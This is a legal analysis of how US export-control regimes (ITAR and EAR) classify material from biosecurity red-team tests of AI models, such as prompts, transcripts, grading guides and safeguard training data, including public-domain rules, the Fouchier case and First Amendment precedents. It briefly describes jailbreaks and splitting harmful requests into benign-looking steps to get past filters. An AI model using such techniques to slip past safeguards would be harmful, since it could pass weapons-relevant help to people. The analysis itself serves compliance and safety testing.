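Before the 2016 rule took effect, the category covered agents developed or modified "for the purpose of" increasing their ability to cause casualties or damage. State replaced that purpose test with the test of traits. Rensselaer's *export controlled materials*, a university guidance page, still quotes the old wording as the current rule, and Bloomfield and colleagues use similar shorthand when they say the ITAR covers agents modified "for military purposes".

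State limited the analysis to changes that are "known" or "reasonably expected" to have the effect because four commenters objected to the proposed wording. They said that researchers don't usually test for these traits, and that the wording might force them to run tests just to avoid breaking the law. Under the final wording, a laboratory doesn't have to do an experiment to classify a strain, but an untested strain can still fall under the ITAR if the change is reasonably expected to have the effect.

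Two other commenters asked State to consider the intent of the research. State declined, partly because it wanted to avoid controls based on intent or end use. It also refused to restore an old exclusion for agents modified for civil applications or to exempt research funded by the National Institutes of Health and two other civilian agencies.

A tester's good motives therefore don't affect the classification. If a model describes a workable way to make anthrax resist treatment, the answer has the same status whether a red-teamer or a terrorist asked for it. The good-faith argument helps testers under section 744.6 of the EAR, which restricts support for weapons work, but it doesn't help them under the ITAR.

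The text doesn't specify whose expectation matters. Because the expectation has to be reasonable, it is most naturally read as that of a competent specialist. The confidence a model states in its own design would then count for little. An engineer who sends a design to a foreign colleague may also commit a civil violation without realizing it, if a virologist would see at once that the design was likely to work.

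### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

Paragraph (b) of Category XIV, the biological paragraph, has the same wording in the July 2026 code as in the 2016 rule. The Department of State revised other parts of Category XIV in a rule effective September 15, 2025, which rewrote one entry on nerve agents and added five more, changed the entry on protective coatings, and added an ingredient of defoliants.

State's other actions in 2026 concerned different subjects. An August notice (Federal Register, 2026) dealt with intelligence-analytics software in Category XI, and a rule in the Federal Register revised an aircraft entry in Category VIII. According to CM Trade Law, State issued two more rules on September 18, one narrowing the controls on some uncrewed underwater vehicles and the other clarifying when State will refuse licenses for particular countries. The second rule could affect who may receive biological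 technical data, but it doesn't change what counts as technical data.

### From the agent to the information

The eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data* covers information "required for" work on a defense article, at any stage from design and development to operation and repair. This information can take the form of drawings, plans, instructions or other documents. The section also covers classified information about defense articles, which could matter if government testers bring their own material. Paragraph (m) of Category XIV controls technical data "directly related to" the articles in that category.

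The definition excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, and basic descriptions of what an article does. The fact that bacteria can evolve resistance to drugs is a general principle. A report that a model "gave a detailed and correct answer about altering anthrax" is probably outside the definition too, because it doesn't explain how to alter anthrax.

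Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even an informal conversation with a foreign national about how a model could help weaponize anthrax might be an ITAR export. That is right if the conversation covers methods, but merely telling a British colleague that the model seems dangerously capable shouldn't count as an export.

Suppose the four-page Nipah file had a fifth page, on preparing the virus in a listed physical form so that it lasts longer outdoors. That page would probably be ITAR technical data, and the American tester would then need State Department approval or an exemption to show it to her Canadian colleague. She could still show him page three, which covers a step specific to producing the virus and remains EAR technology.

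Page five also shows how the ITAR fill some of the gaps in the EAR's information entries. Those entries fit drying and stabilizing poorly, and 1E001 doesn't cover use. The ITAR definition of technical data includes information for "operation", which could cover instructions for spreading a weaponized agent, although the word fits equipment better than organisms. Category XIV also lists equipment specially designed to disperse the agents it controls, so plans for that equipment are technical data too. Information about spreading natural agents in ordinary form, however, generally remains outside both lists.

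Section 120.33 doesn't define "required". The EAR limit the word to information "peculiarly responsible" for an item's controlled characteristics, but they are another agency's rules. An exporter could argue for the same reading under the ITAR, because treating a lesson in sterile technique as arms data would make little sense. The phrase "directly related" in paragraph (m) supports this argument but doesn't settle it.

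Category XIV also includes some purely defensive items, such as certain vaccines that the Department of Defense alone paid for, reagents it funded for detecting the 12 agents, and countermeasures still in development with its money. Technical data about these items fall under paragraph (m), although there are exceptions for some countermeasures, such as those that the contract identifies as having both civil and military uses. A tester who used unpublished data on a military plague vaccine to judge whether a model's design would defeat it might therefore be handling ITAR-controlled data even before the model produced any output.

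Paragraph (i) could be more awkward for AI companies. It covers modeling or simulation tools for the design, development or employment of biological weapons, if they were developed or produced under a Defense Department contract "or other funding authorization". State's examples are programs that estimate the effects of an attack so that planners can reduce them. An ordinary commercial model doesn't fit, because the Defense Department didn't fund its development for that purpose. A version might fit if its developer used Defense Department money to train it specially to simulate weapons design for testing. The model itself would then be a defense article, regardless of what any individual answer contained.

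### Technical data for something nobody has made

Suppose a tester asks a model to design a version of a listed bacterium that standard drugs can't treat. The model proposes several genetic changes and explains each one. Nobody has made the strain, and nobody involved intends to. The USML controls data about defense articles, but no such article exists in this case.

The answer can still be technical data because section 120.33 covers information required for "design" and "development", which come before the finished product. The eCFR's *§ 120.43 Development, production, and related terms; Basic and applied research* defines development much as the EAR does, including design research and design concepts. If controls began only with the first prototype, a company could freely send abroad complete plans for a missile it hadn't yet built.

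Paragraph (b)(1) supports this reading because a specialist can form an expectation about a genetic change before anyone makes it. When a commenter observed that the rule would control technical data and research and development related to these agents, State replied in 2016 that such control was appropriate, given how narrow the paragraph had become.

The text might suggest that an article must exist before data about it is controlled, because paragraph (b)(1) describes agents "having" certain modifications and paragraph (m) covers data related to articles that the category enumerates. But the USML describes nearly everything on it as though it existed, so the same reasoning would exempt plans for a missile that has not been built.

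A better objection is that the design might not work. Information can hardly be "required" for making an agent if following it would produce a dead culture or an ordinary strain. Models often give wrong answers that sound plausible, and errors in biology are hard to spot. Engineers can check much of a missile design by calculation, but the only conclusive test of an altered bacterium may be to make it, which no safety team should do just to determine whether the ITAR applies.

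The classification therefore depends heavily on expert judgment about the design. A vague suggestion that some change might defeat a drug is probably too general to be technical data. A specific change that a specialist would expect to work probably qualifies, even if nobody has tried it. An answer that is mostly right but contains an error falls between these cases. Part of it may still be required for the agent, so one mistake doesn't remove the whole transcript from ITAR control.

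Grading can make the material more sensitive. If an expert writes that one of the model's proposed changes to a pathogen would fail and supplies one that would succeed, the correction is closer to conventional technical data than anything the model wrote. Even a short comment such as "this would work" removes doubt about the design. Graders' comments therefore warrant more caution than the raw transcripts.

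Neither section mentions AI. In December 2025, Bloomfield and colleagues asked State and Commerce for practical guidance on these tests. A developer can ask State for a commodity jurisdiction determination, a formal decision on which regime applies to a particular design.

### Can advice be a "defense service"?

The ITAR control assistance as well as information. The eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* defines defense services to include assisting or training foreign persons in the design, production, testing or use of defense articles, among other activities. Giving foreign persons controlled technical data is also a defense service, as is military training of foreign forces. The rule applies in the United States and abroad.

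An American biologist might advise an AI developer in Paris whose model has answered questions about altered anthrax. If she tells the engineers that the model answers too freely and suggests ways to train it to refuse, her advice is probably not a defense service, because it concerns a language model, which is not ordinarily a defense article. But if she explains which of the genetic changes the model proposed would work, or corrects one that wouldn't, she has probably furnished technical data. That would make her help a defense service regardless of what the engineers do with it.

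She might instead only mark each answer right or wrong. The engineers already have the answers, which their own model wrote in Paris. But if she marks a specific design right, they learn that it should work, which a weapons maker would want to know. It would be safer to report how many answers were correct without saying which.

Using only published papers reduces the risk but may not remove it, because the assistance part of the definition of a defense service doesn't require the adviser to disclose technical data. Brown University's *Defense Services* warns faculty that even public-domain information can form part of a defense service if they use it to train or aid a foreign military unit. That is a serious concern for an adviser to a defense ministry's laboratory. The argument is much weaker for a civilian AI company, because engineers who are trying to block weapons advice aren't designing,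 producing or using an agent.

This resembles the argument that section 744.6 of the EAR doesn't prohibit biosecurity tests, except that section 744.6 depends on what the person knows, while section 120.32 doesn't mention knowledge. If the Paris client turned out to be secretly developing an agent, the biologist's ignorance would protect her from criminal charges more reliably than from a civil penalty.

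The rule can also cover Americans who work for foreign employers. WorldECR (2020), a trade publication on export controls, reports that DDTC answered 14 common questions about U.S. persons who provide defense services abroad, including when they must register and obtain authorization. A U.S. citizen on the red team of a London AI company might therefore need State Department approval for part of her job, even if no document crosses the U.S. border.

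In July 2024, the Department of State proposed to specify that assistance includes "consulting" as well as training. It said this would clarify the existing control, not add a new one, because it doesn't regard training as only direct instruction. The proposal would also have deleted the part about technical data as redundant, since other sections already control sending such data to foreign persons. The definition in the June 2026 code contained neither change. An adviser shouldn't read much into the absence of "consulting", because State thinks the current wording already covers some consulting.

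### What changes when the ITAR apply

Exporters check the USML before the Commerce list, and the result makes a large practical difference because the ITAR don't give Australia Group members the general relief from licensing that the EAR do. Bloomfield and colleagues say that State must authorize virtually every export of technical data to a foreign person, and that the exemptions for Canada, the United Kingdom and Australia exclude controlled information about biological agents. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), State's latest rule on the exemption for the United Kingdom and Australia did not loosen the exemption's list of excluded technologies.

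A mixed team could therefore discuss most of a test together but have to exclude some members from the rest. The German virologist can read how to grow a listed virus, but not how to prepare it in a form that (b)(2) describes. She may be the person best able to judge whether the model's answer on that point is correct.

State can approve the transfer, and its 2016 comments suggest that a protective purpose can justify approval. A commenter had called the biological paragraph an "empty box," arguing that licensing these agents for export would always violate the Biological Weapons Convention. State disagreed because the Convention permits work on countermeasures. An applicant could reasonably describe testing an AI model as protective, although it isn't the same as developing a vaccine.

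State has a policy of denial for some countries, meaning it will normally refuse an application. The details vary and can change quickly. In its 2025 revisions, State allowed case-by-case exceptions for South Sudan but removed one for Sudan, according to DLA Piper (2025). The September 2026 rule updated the country entries again and took effect immediately, so a developer should check a colleague's country against the current text even if it last checked that summer.

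## What information is exempt because it is public or basic research?

Information that is already public generally needs no license under either regime, even if it explains how to produce a listed pathogen. The EAR also exclude research that its authors intend to publish, while the ITAR do so only for research at accredited U.S. colleges and universities. A company's confidential biosecurity test is usually not exempt under either regime. The hardest case is a model's answer that combines public facts into something nobody has published.

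### The exclusions side by side

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology falls outside the EAR once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". It can be made available through, for example, journals that anyone can buy, open libraries, open conferences or public websites. If a method specific to producing Nipah virus has appeared in such a journal, the American tester can email it to a colleague in Singapore without a license, although the rule against supporting weapons work still applies to her.

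The ITAR instead use a fixed list. To be in the public domain under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 120.34 Public domain*, information must be published and generally available through bookstores and newsstands, subscriptions, second-class mail, public libraries, patents, open conferences in the United States, government-approved release, or university research. The list doesn't mention websites, so a paper that exists only on a public website may not be in the "public domain" under the ITAR unless an agency approved its release, even though it is "published" under the EAR.

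In a 2015 proposed rule, *International Traffic in Arms*, the State Department called this list "unnecessarily limiting in scope" and suggested a general test that would have covered public websites. The list is still in the regulations.

| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Public channels | Any channel open to the public, with no restriction on passing the information on | Only the channels on the list |
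| Public websites | Count | Count if an agency approved the release; otherwise doubtful |
| Open conferences | Count anywhere | Count in the United States |
| Manuscripts on their way to co-authors, editors or reviewers | Excluded if the authors intend publication | No equivalent provision |
| Fundamental research | Open to any researcher, including a company's | Accredited U.S. institutions of higher learning only |
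| General scientific principles | No exclusion in these sections, but general technique is seldom "required" for a listed agent | Excluded if schools and universities commonly teach them |

The last row rarely decides a difficult case, because a detail that only specialists know isn't something schools commonly teach.

### Why a confidential test rarely counts as fundamental research

The EAR's exclusion for fundamental research isn't limited to universities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The agency's *Deemed Exports FAQs* adds that research intended for publication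 qualifies whether or not a journal ever accepts it. An AI company could therefore qualify if it wrote a set of harmless questions and planned to release the full set with the answers.

In most biosecurity tests, the developer publishes scores and a summary but keeps the transcripts, reference answers and working jailbreaks private. The fundamental research exclusion covers only technology that the researchers intend to publish, so publishing a summary doesn't exempt the transcripts. An outside evaluator who signs a confidentiality agreement has usually also accepted a restriction on publication.

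A document's status can also change during a test. Suppose a team plans to publish all its results, but the model gives an unpublished method for producing a listed virus, and the company decides to keep that transcript confidential. Under a note to the regulation, technology in research results becomes subject to the EAR once a company decides to restrict it, if it is otherwise the kind of information the EAR cover. A Chinese engineer on the team who could read the transcript before the decision might need a license to read it afterward.

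Safety review causes a similar problem. Research can undergo some kinds of review before publication and still count as intended for publication. A company may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, and a sponsor may check that it doesn't reveal the sponsor's proprietary information. A company's review for biological hazards isn't one of the permitted kinds, because researchers aren't free to publish a passage if a reviewer can strike it out as dangerous.

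U.S. government review is treated more favorably when researchers seek it voluntarily. Their work then counts as intended for publication if they release it in line with the review. A developer could use this route for a paper on its testing methods, but it wouldn't cover any material the government asked it to hold back.

The exclusion also covers only the results of research. If a developer gives a university team confidential reference answers about a listed agent, those answers remain subject to the EAR even if the team will publish all its own findings. A foreign graduate student on the team might need a license to read the answers but not to work on the resulting paper.

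The ITAR's exclusion for fundamental research also depends on where the research is done. It covers only research at accredited U.S. institutions of higher learning, so work at a company's laboratory or a British government institute can't qualify, however open it is. Work at a U.S. university can qualify, but not if the university or its researchers accept restrictions on publishing the results, or if the government funds the work and attaches access controls. A developer therefore can't exempt the results of a confidential test by hiring a university to run it.

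### Ten published facts and one unpublished procedure

It is harder to say whether the exclusion for public information covers a model's own answers. Developers train models largely on public text, and Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* accepts that many answers repeat what anyone could look up. But it argues, as do Bloomfield and colleagues, that a model can also combine scattered facts into guidance that no source contains.

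Suppose a red-teamer asks a model about producing a listed virus, and it gives her ten facts, each from a different journal article available in public libraries. She can share all ten with a foreign colleague without a license because they were already public, even though the model gave them to her privately. The model may have saved her weeks of reading, which testers could count as uplift, but that doesn't make the facts controlled.

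She then asks the model to turn the facts into a procedure. The model arranges them in the only order that works. That order is additional information that doesn't appear in the ten articles or anywhere else in print. Since nobody has made it available to the public, neither exclusion covers it on a plain reading.

To need a license under the EAR, the procedure must also be "required" for producing the virus. It probably meets that test if the order of its steps is what makes it succeed for this virus in particular, but if the same order works for any virus, it is probably general technique.

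A procedure that experts could have worked out isn't available to the public until someone works it out and releases it. Someone could argue that models only repeat public knowledge, since a competent virologist with the ten articles would work out the order of the steps herself. That argument is good when the order is obvious, as when a laboratory has to grow something before purifying it, but much weaker when a specialist would need months of failed experiments to find the order.

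Neither section has a rule for compilations. By contrast, the 2009 executive order on classified information lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if the collection reveals something that the items don't reveal separately. Without such a rule, export officials would have to decide whether a compilation is itself new information. An alphabetical list of ten facts clearly isn't new information, but a working procedure may well be.

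Just Security adds a third argument, that a model writes each answer for one person, which isn't the same as publishing it. This matters only if the answer contains something new, because public information stays public when a model repeats it in private. For models already on the market, a reasonable reply is that an answer begins to resemble published information if the model gives it to anyone who asks. But answers vary with the wording of the question, and safeguards block some of them. The reply also fails for a model that is still in testing, since the public can't use it.

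Just Security describes tests in which the Law Reform Institute and a former State Department classification expert put straightforward questions to models from four U.S. developers. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one weapons category. The article withholds the categories, so they may not have included biology, and it doesn't explain how the expert ruled out public sources. Nobody built anything to check the answers. The tests suggest that models can go beyond public information, but they don't show how often answers about biology do.

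In practice, a test team can look for a published source. If a grader can attach a published article that contains the whole procedure, the procedure is not subject to the EAR. If she can find only the ten separate facts, she should treat the procedure as unpublished and ask whether it is "required". A source may exist even if she doesn't find it, but a company relying on the exclusion would want to be able to cite one.

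### Secrecy keeps information under control

These rules conflict with good biosecurity practice. Suppose a model supplies a missing step for producing Nipah virus, and a grader confirms that it should work. Most safety specialists would want the team to keep the step confidential and show it only to people who need it. But keeping it confidential leaves it under the EAR, so the team needs a license or a license exception to show it to a Singaporean expert. If the team posted the step on a public website, the EAR would no longer control it.

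The government has some reason to exclude public information, since a license requirement does little to keep such information from foreign governments and burdens ordinary science. But the exclusion depends on whether information is available, regardless of how dangerous it is. A team that withholds dangerous findings therefore has more legal work to do than one that publishes them.

Publishing a censored version of a study exempts the public part from export controls, but the part the team has chosen to restrict stays controlled. During the dispute over bird-flu research in 2011 and 2012, U.S. advisers at first wanted two papers on H5N1 influenza to appear without some details of their methods. According to *A Holistic Assessment of the Risks and Benefits*, a paper about the laboratory synthesis of horsepox virus, export controls would then have kept those details from public health partners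 abroad.

The paper overstates the rule when it claims that unpublished research needs a license before anyone can discuss it with people outside the United States. EAR99 information usually does not need one, nor does most pathogen information going to Australia Group members. The license requirement is still a problem for countries outside the group, such as Indonesia and Vietnam, which have had human cases of H5N1 and need to know what to watch for.

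### Does publication itself need permission?

Under the EAR, publishing unclassified technology generally needs no permission. The Code of Federal Regulations (2001) gives the example of a scientist who wanted to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal. He needed no license, because the EAR didn't cover technology that the transaction itself would make public. Section 734.7 now exempts the steps before publication more explicitly. An author can send a manuscript or a dataset to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers if she intends it to become public once they accept it.

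The exclusion requires an intent to publish, so a developer couldn't send a confidential transcript to a Chinese specialist and claim the exclusion by calling him a reviewer. It also wouldn't cover a secret appendix sent with a public paper. Under Section 734.7, some encryption software and certain computer files that can make firearms stay under the EAR even after publication, but the section has no such exception for biology.

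The ITAR are less clear. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* places public-domain information outside the controls but requires a license to disclose technical data to a foreign person by any means. A paper isn't public until someone publishes it, and publishing discloses it to foreign readers, so publication itself could require a license. The EAR avoid this problem with their provision on manuscripts, but the ITAR have no such provision.

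The Department of State holds that authors need approval before they put technical data into the public domain, whether in a journal, at a conference or on a website. In 2015 it proposed a paragraph that would state this requirement more explicitly, and said that the requirement itself was "not new." It also said that technical data released without approval remain technical data. Under the proposal, a person who passed such data on would commit a violation only if she knew they had been released without approval.

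State never put that paragraph into the public-domain section, where paragraph (b) is now an empty placeholder. One can therefore argue that the text doesn't require government approval, which only one of the section's eight routes mentions. A reader who finds a book in a library has no reason to ask whether State cleared it. The argument is weaker for an author whose data aren't yet public, because the requirement to license disclosures to foreign persons still applies, and State has said how it reads that requirement.

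An AI company that wants to publish a model's answer about an altered anthrax strain should therefore assume that it needs approval if the answer contains technical data. A separate ITAR exemption covers data that the responsible agency has approved for unlimited public release, even if nobody has published them yet. It applies even to exports to countries that the other general exemptions exclude. But the agency would have to be willing to let anyone in the world read the answer, so this exemption is of little use for dangerous material.

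### The Dutch flu manuscript

The best-known attempt to require an export license for a biology paper took place in the Netherlands. In September 2011, the virologist Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam announced that his team had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble those of humans. He submitted the paper to *Science*, an American journal. The U.S. biosecurity advisory board first opposed full publication, then reversed its position in March 2012 over the objections of a third of its members.

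The Dutch government then decided that sending the manuscript outside the European Union required a license, because the EU's control list included this type of virus (Enemark, 2017, *Influenza Virus Research and Eu Export Regulations*). This was the first such demand in Europe. Fouchier faced up to six years in prison or a fine of €78,000 if he sent the paper without a license. He applied under protest, and the government granted the license on April 27, 2012. His employer then challenged the requirement in court.

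EU law at the time excluded technology "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research", and Fouchier relied on both exclusions. His lawyer argued that the methods were already well known and that the team only wanted to understand how the virus spreads between mammals. On September 20, 2013, the district court in Haarlem rejected both arguments. It found that the team had gone beyond known methods by selecting and describing the genetic changes that made the virus spread. It also thought that making an airborne virus was a practical goal, which took the work outside basic research. According to CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, the court said that exceptions should be read strictly and that scientists don't have the right to decide whether their work is basic.

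The Dutch court's first finding is close to the argument about ten facts and one procedure. Fouchier and two colleagues had said that their paper would give little help to a bad actor because methods for making similar viruses were already published. Enemark replies that a paper also assembles and explains scattered information, work that can otherwise take much time and skill. The court relied more narrowly on the discovery that Fouchier's team had made in the laboratory. A model that arranges published facts has not done an experiment, so the ruling supports controls on its answer only by analogy.

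In 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the ruling without deciding whether the research was basic or whether the government could demand a license. The court reasoned that Fouchier no longer had a legal interest in the case because he had received his license. Sources give different dates for the decision: June 18 (Enemark), June 22 (slides hosted by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, 2021), and July 15 (Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, 2015).

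In an interview with Arms Control Law, the Dutch biosecurity researcher Koos van der Bruggen said that most people involved thought scientists still had to ask for a license. Anyone who disagreed should go to court before applying. He also pointed out that, formally, publishing in a Dutch journal might not have needed a license, even though readers around the world would soon have had the paper.

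The Dutch rulings do not bind Commerce, State or any other U.S. agency. The courts were applying an EU regulation that has since been replaced, and the appeal court set aside the only ruling on the merits. The EU regulation defined basic research by its purpose, while the EAR exemption depends mainly on whether the researchers are free to publish the results and intend to do so. A U.S. scientist would probably not need an EAR license to send the same paper to a foreign journal. The ITAR probably wouldn't apply either, because increased transmissibility isn't one of the traits that bring a genetically modified agent under them.

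The case is more useful as a warning to developers who work with European partners. A German institute that sends its own unpublished findings to California has to follow European export law and can't assume that intending to publish the findings will exempt them.

### How far does the First Amendment protect technical speech?

American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that require official permission before someone speaks. Several people have challenged export controls on this ground. Their cases give publication some protection but leave much undecided.

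Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a divided panel of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that the EAR's licensing system for such code was an unconstitutional prior restraint because it gave officials too much discretion and lacked firm deadlines and prompt review by a court. The panel stressed that its holding was narrow. The full court then agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion, and the government relaxed the encryption rules before there was a new decision. Lawyers can still draw on the opinion's arguments, but it is not binding precedent.

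The Sixth Circuit issued a lasting ruling in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that courts should consider what code can do, and that national security might justify some regulation. Because the export rules had changed, it sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the controls were valid.

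*Junger* helps a biologist who wants to publish, because an article about a virus is more obviously speech than a computer program is. A detailed protocol is a harder case. It explains something to the reader, but it also tells the reader how to make a dangerous object, and a court might give considerable weight to those instructions.

That tension was central to *Defense Distributed v. U.S. Department of State*. In 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group, posted files for 3D-printing a pistol, and State told it to take them down because they might be ITAR technical data. The group sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the controls while the case continued. The majority cited the public interest in national security and reasoned that nobody could reliably recall the files once they were online. It didn't decide the First Amendment question, though a dissenting judge thought State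 had imposed a prior restraint. The parties later settled. When Commerce took over the control of many firearms in 2020, it added the exception that keeps some production-ready gun files under the EAR even after someone posts them online.

The nearest American case for the argument about combining public facts is *United States v. Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer said he had used unclassified sources, but the judge found that the article contained important ideas that weren't public. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. The judge applied the Atomic Energy Act, not export law, and no higher court reviewed his reasoning. The case still shows that a judge may consider what an article reveals as a whole.

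Most biosecurity testing, however, involves private exchanges rather than publication, such as a red-teamer showing a transcript to one colleague or an evaluator sending a report to a client. The Ninth Circuit considered this kind of exchange in *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), after a jury convicted a company of exporting know-how for missile parts to French firms. The court held that the government may require licenses for such transfers, and that the First Amendment doesn't protect helping foreign companies obtain military equipment. But it ordered a new trial because it read the law more narrowly, as covering only data directly related to items on the Munitions List. If the data also had peaceful uses, the company had to know or have reason to know of the prohibited use.

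Private exchanges keep some First Amendment protection. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court reviewed a ban on giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist groups. The Court accepted that the ban restricted speech because of its content and examined it closely, but upheld it even for people who wanted to teach peaceful skills, who remained free to speak independently of the groups. A tester who challenged an export license requirement could argue that her audience is a fellow safety researcher, not a terrorist group, and that the agency's delays prevent useful work. The government would answer that it restricts only a transfer to a particular foreign person and must be able to check who that person is.

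Under these cases, the tester who shows page three of the Nipah file to a Singaporean colleague has a weaker constitutional claim than a scientist who wants to publish the same page.

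## How would the prompts, answers, reports and safeguard data from a test be classified?

A developer normally classifies its own test material without asking the government. Most prompts, multiple-choice questions and score reports would probably be EAR99 and would rarely need a license. Unpublished answers and grading guides are more likely to fall under the ITAR or ECCN 1E001, because they can contain methods specific to a listed agent. State and Commerce will rule on doubtful items, but State's ruling can take longer than the test itself.

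### The order of review

An exporter checks the USML first because the EAR do not cover anything under the State Department's exclusive control. For biology, the ITAR apply if the information is directly related to an agent in Category XIV, such as an anthrax strain with a genetic change expected to make it resist treatment. In that case, the exporter does not need to check the Commerce Control List.

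If it isn't, she looks for an entry on the Commerce Control List, usually 1E001 (development and production) or 1E351 (disposal). If no entry covers the information, it is EAR99.

She then asks whether the information is public or comes from fundamental research. She checks the lists first because the two regimes define these exclusions differently, so she needs to know which regime applies. However, if the whole method appears in a journal that anyone can subscribe to, it counts as public under both regimes, and she can share it without working through the lists.

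The reader's country matters only after that, along with any sign that the reader wants the material for a weapon.

Parts of a single conversation can be classified differently. If a model gives general advice on cell culture, then describes an unpublished step specific to producing Nipah virus, and then explains how to prepare the virus in a listed physical form, a red-teamer would need permission from both the Commerce and State Departments to send the whole log to a colleague in Singapore.

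### Doing it yourself

Neither agency requires a developer to ask for a ruling. BIS says exporters who are unsure "may" request one, and eCFR's *§ 120.4 Commodity jurisdiction* describes State's procedure as one for cases of doubt. The developer remains responsible for the classification, and an honest mistake can still lead to a civil penalty.

The volume of material makes classification difficult. Just Security notes that classifying technical information typically takes an expert hours. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes an exercise on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios that produced 6,829 conversations containing 27,766 prompts and responses. At an hour per conversation, one full-time reviewer would need more than three years to classify them.

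A team would have to sort the material before reading it closely. It could set aside conversations that mention no listed agent, though a jailbreak may refer to an agent by a code name. It should also review whole conversations, because a reviewer who reads one message at a time could miss a harmful request split into steps that look benign. The Frontier Model Forum warns that users can get past automated filters this way.

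Participants in that exercise also wrote attack plans, and facilitators removed phrases such as "the LLM told me" before experts graded the plans. Such editing keeps the graders impartial but doesn't affect a plan's classification, which depends on what the plan would enable someone to do.

### Asking for a ruling

A developer in doubt can make three kinds of request:

| Request | Agency | Question it answers | Official time |
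|---|---|---|---|
| Commodity jurisdiction determination | DDTC | Does the USML cover this item? | Preliminary response in 10 working days, no fixed deadline for the final one |
| Classification request | BIS | Which ECCN covers it, or is it EAR99? | 14 calendar days |
| Advisory opinion | BIS | How does BIS read a rule, or does a particular transfer need a license? | 30 calendar days |

Under the eCFR's *§ 120.12 Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, the applicant files Form DS-4076, and State consults Defense and Commerce where appropriate. The applicant doesn't have to register with DDTC first, which helps an AI company that has never dealt in arms. A March 2026 State Department notice in the Federal Register estimated 300 requests, each taking four hours to prepare.

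The procedure suits hardware better than transcripts. State considers an article's form, fit, function and performance, and the history of its design and use. A model's answer about an altered bacterium has no form or fit, and its history may be one short conversation. The applicant would therefore have to explain what the answer would let someone do and whether a specialist would expect it to work.

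If State hasn't decided after 45 days, the applicant may ask for expedited processing. A company that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a deputy assistant secretary, who has 30 days to answer, and then to the assistant secretary. BIS's *What is a Commodity Jurisdiction request* explains that a determination only identifies the agency that licenses the item. It doesn't give the company permission to export.

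BIS expects an applicant requesting a classification to propose an ECCN and give reasons, or to explain why they couldn't choose one. Each request can cover up to six items. Classifying the 6,829 conversations would therefore take 1,139 requests, though BIS can make exceptions for related items. An advisory opinion is more useful for a question about the rules themselves, such as whether section 744.6 restricts a planned test.

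The regulations are inconsistent about whether a BIS classification establishes that an item is subject to the EAR. BIS's *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions*, which sets the 14-day and 30-day limits, says the response will tell the applicant whether the item is subject to the EAR. But the section on how to apply says that nobody may rely on a classification as evidence that it is. The warning is safer to follow, since BIS can't decide what the USML covers. A company unsure about both jurisdiction and classification would therefore go to State first and then to BIS. Even if State finished on day 45 and BIS met its 14-day limit, the two rulings would take about two months.

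One paragraph of the BIS rules explicitly mentions AI models. It lets a developer ask whether the amount of computation used to train its model places the model under ECCN 4E091, an entry created by the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule. That entry covers the model itself, so it doesn't help classify a model's answer about Nipah virus. BIS has also announced that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule and plans to rescind it.

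BIS can take longer than its official time limits. It took more than five months to answer the exporter who asked about the General Technology Note. Recent figures cover license applications rather than classification requests, though some of the same staff probably handle both. BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 60 in 2024. In *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, 56% of respondents reported average reviews of more than 180 days. The survey had only 31 substantive responses, and exporters with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, so the BIS average is the better guide to a typical license review.

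These procedures would be more useful between tests than during them. A developer could submit a few typical documents from its last test, such as a grading guide and a transcript, and use the rulings to judge similar material in the next one. A ruling would apply only to the documents submitted, but it would show how officials interpret "required" in biology.

### Eight kinds of test material

No published ruling from BIS or DDTC appears to address biosecurity tests of AI models, so the classifications below are analysis with no official standing. They apply only to unpublished material that doesn't qualify as fundamental research.

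| Material | Likely regime | Deciding fact | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice question | EAR99 | Whether the correct option reveals a detail peculiar to a listed agent | Low |
| Elicitation prompt | EAR99 | Whether it only asks for a method or also supplies part of one | Low if it only asks, moderate otherwise |
| Model answer about producing a listed pathogen | EAR, under 1E001 | Whether any step is peculiar to that pathogen | Moderate |
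| Answer about a modification covered by the USML | ITAR | Whether a specialist would reasonably expect the change to work | Moderate if specific, high if vague or partly wrong |
| Expert grading guide | ITAR or 1E001, depending on the agent | Whether it states correct technical details or only general criteria | Low if it gives a detailed method |
| Report with scores only | EAR99 | Whether it includes a sample answer or a grader's correction | Low |
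| Report with transcripts | The regime of each transcript inside it | What the most sensitive passage contains | Same as for the transcripts |
| Labeled data for training a misuse classifier | Mixed | Whether the harmful examples contain working methods | High |

Bloomfield and colleagues support parts of this analysis. They say that work on prompts seeking ricin protocols may be EAR-controlled, and that testing protocols that reveal how to weaponize anthrax may be ITAR-controlled. Reports of dangerous capabilities could fall under either regime, they say, and building safeguards could also involve controlled transfers. They don't analyze each document separately or distinguish prompts that ask for information from prompts that supply it.

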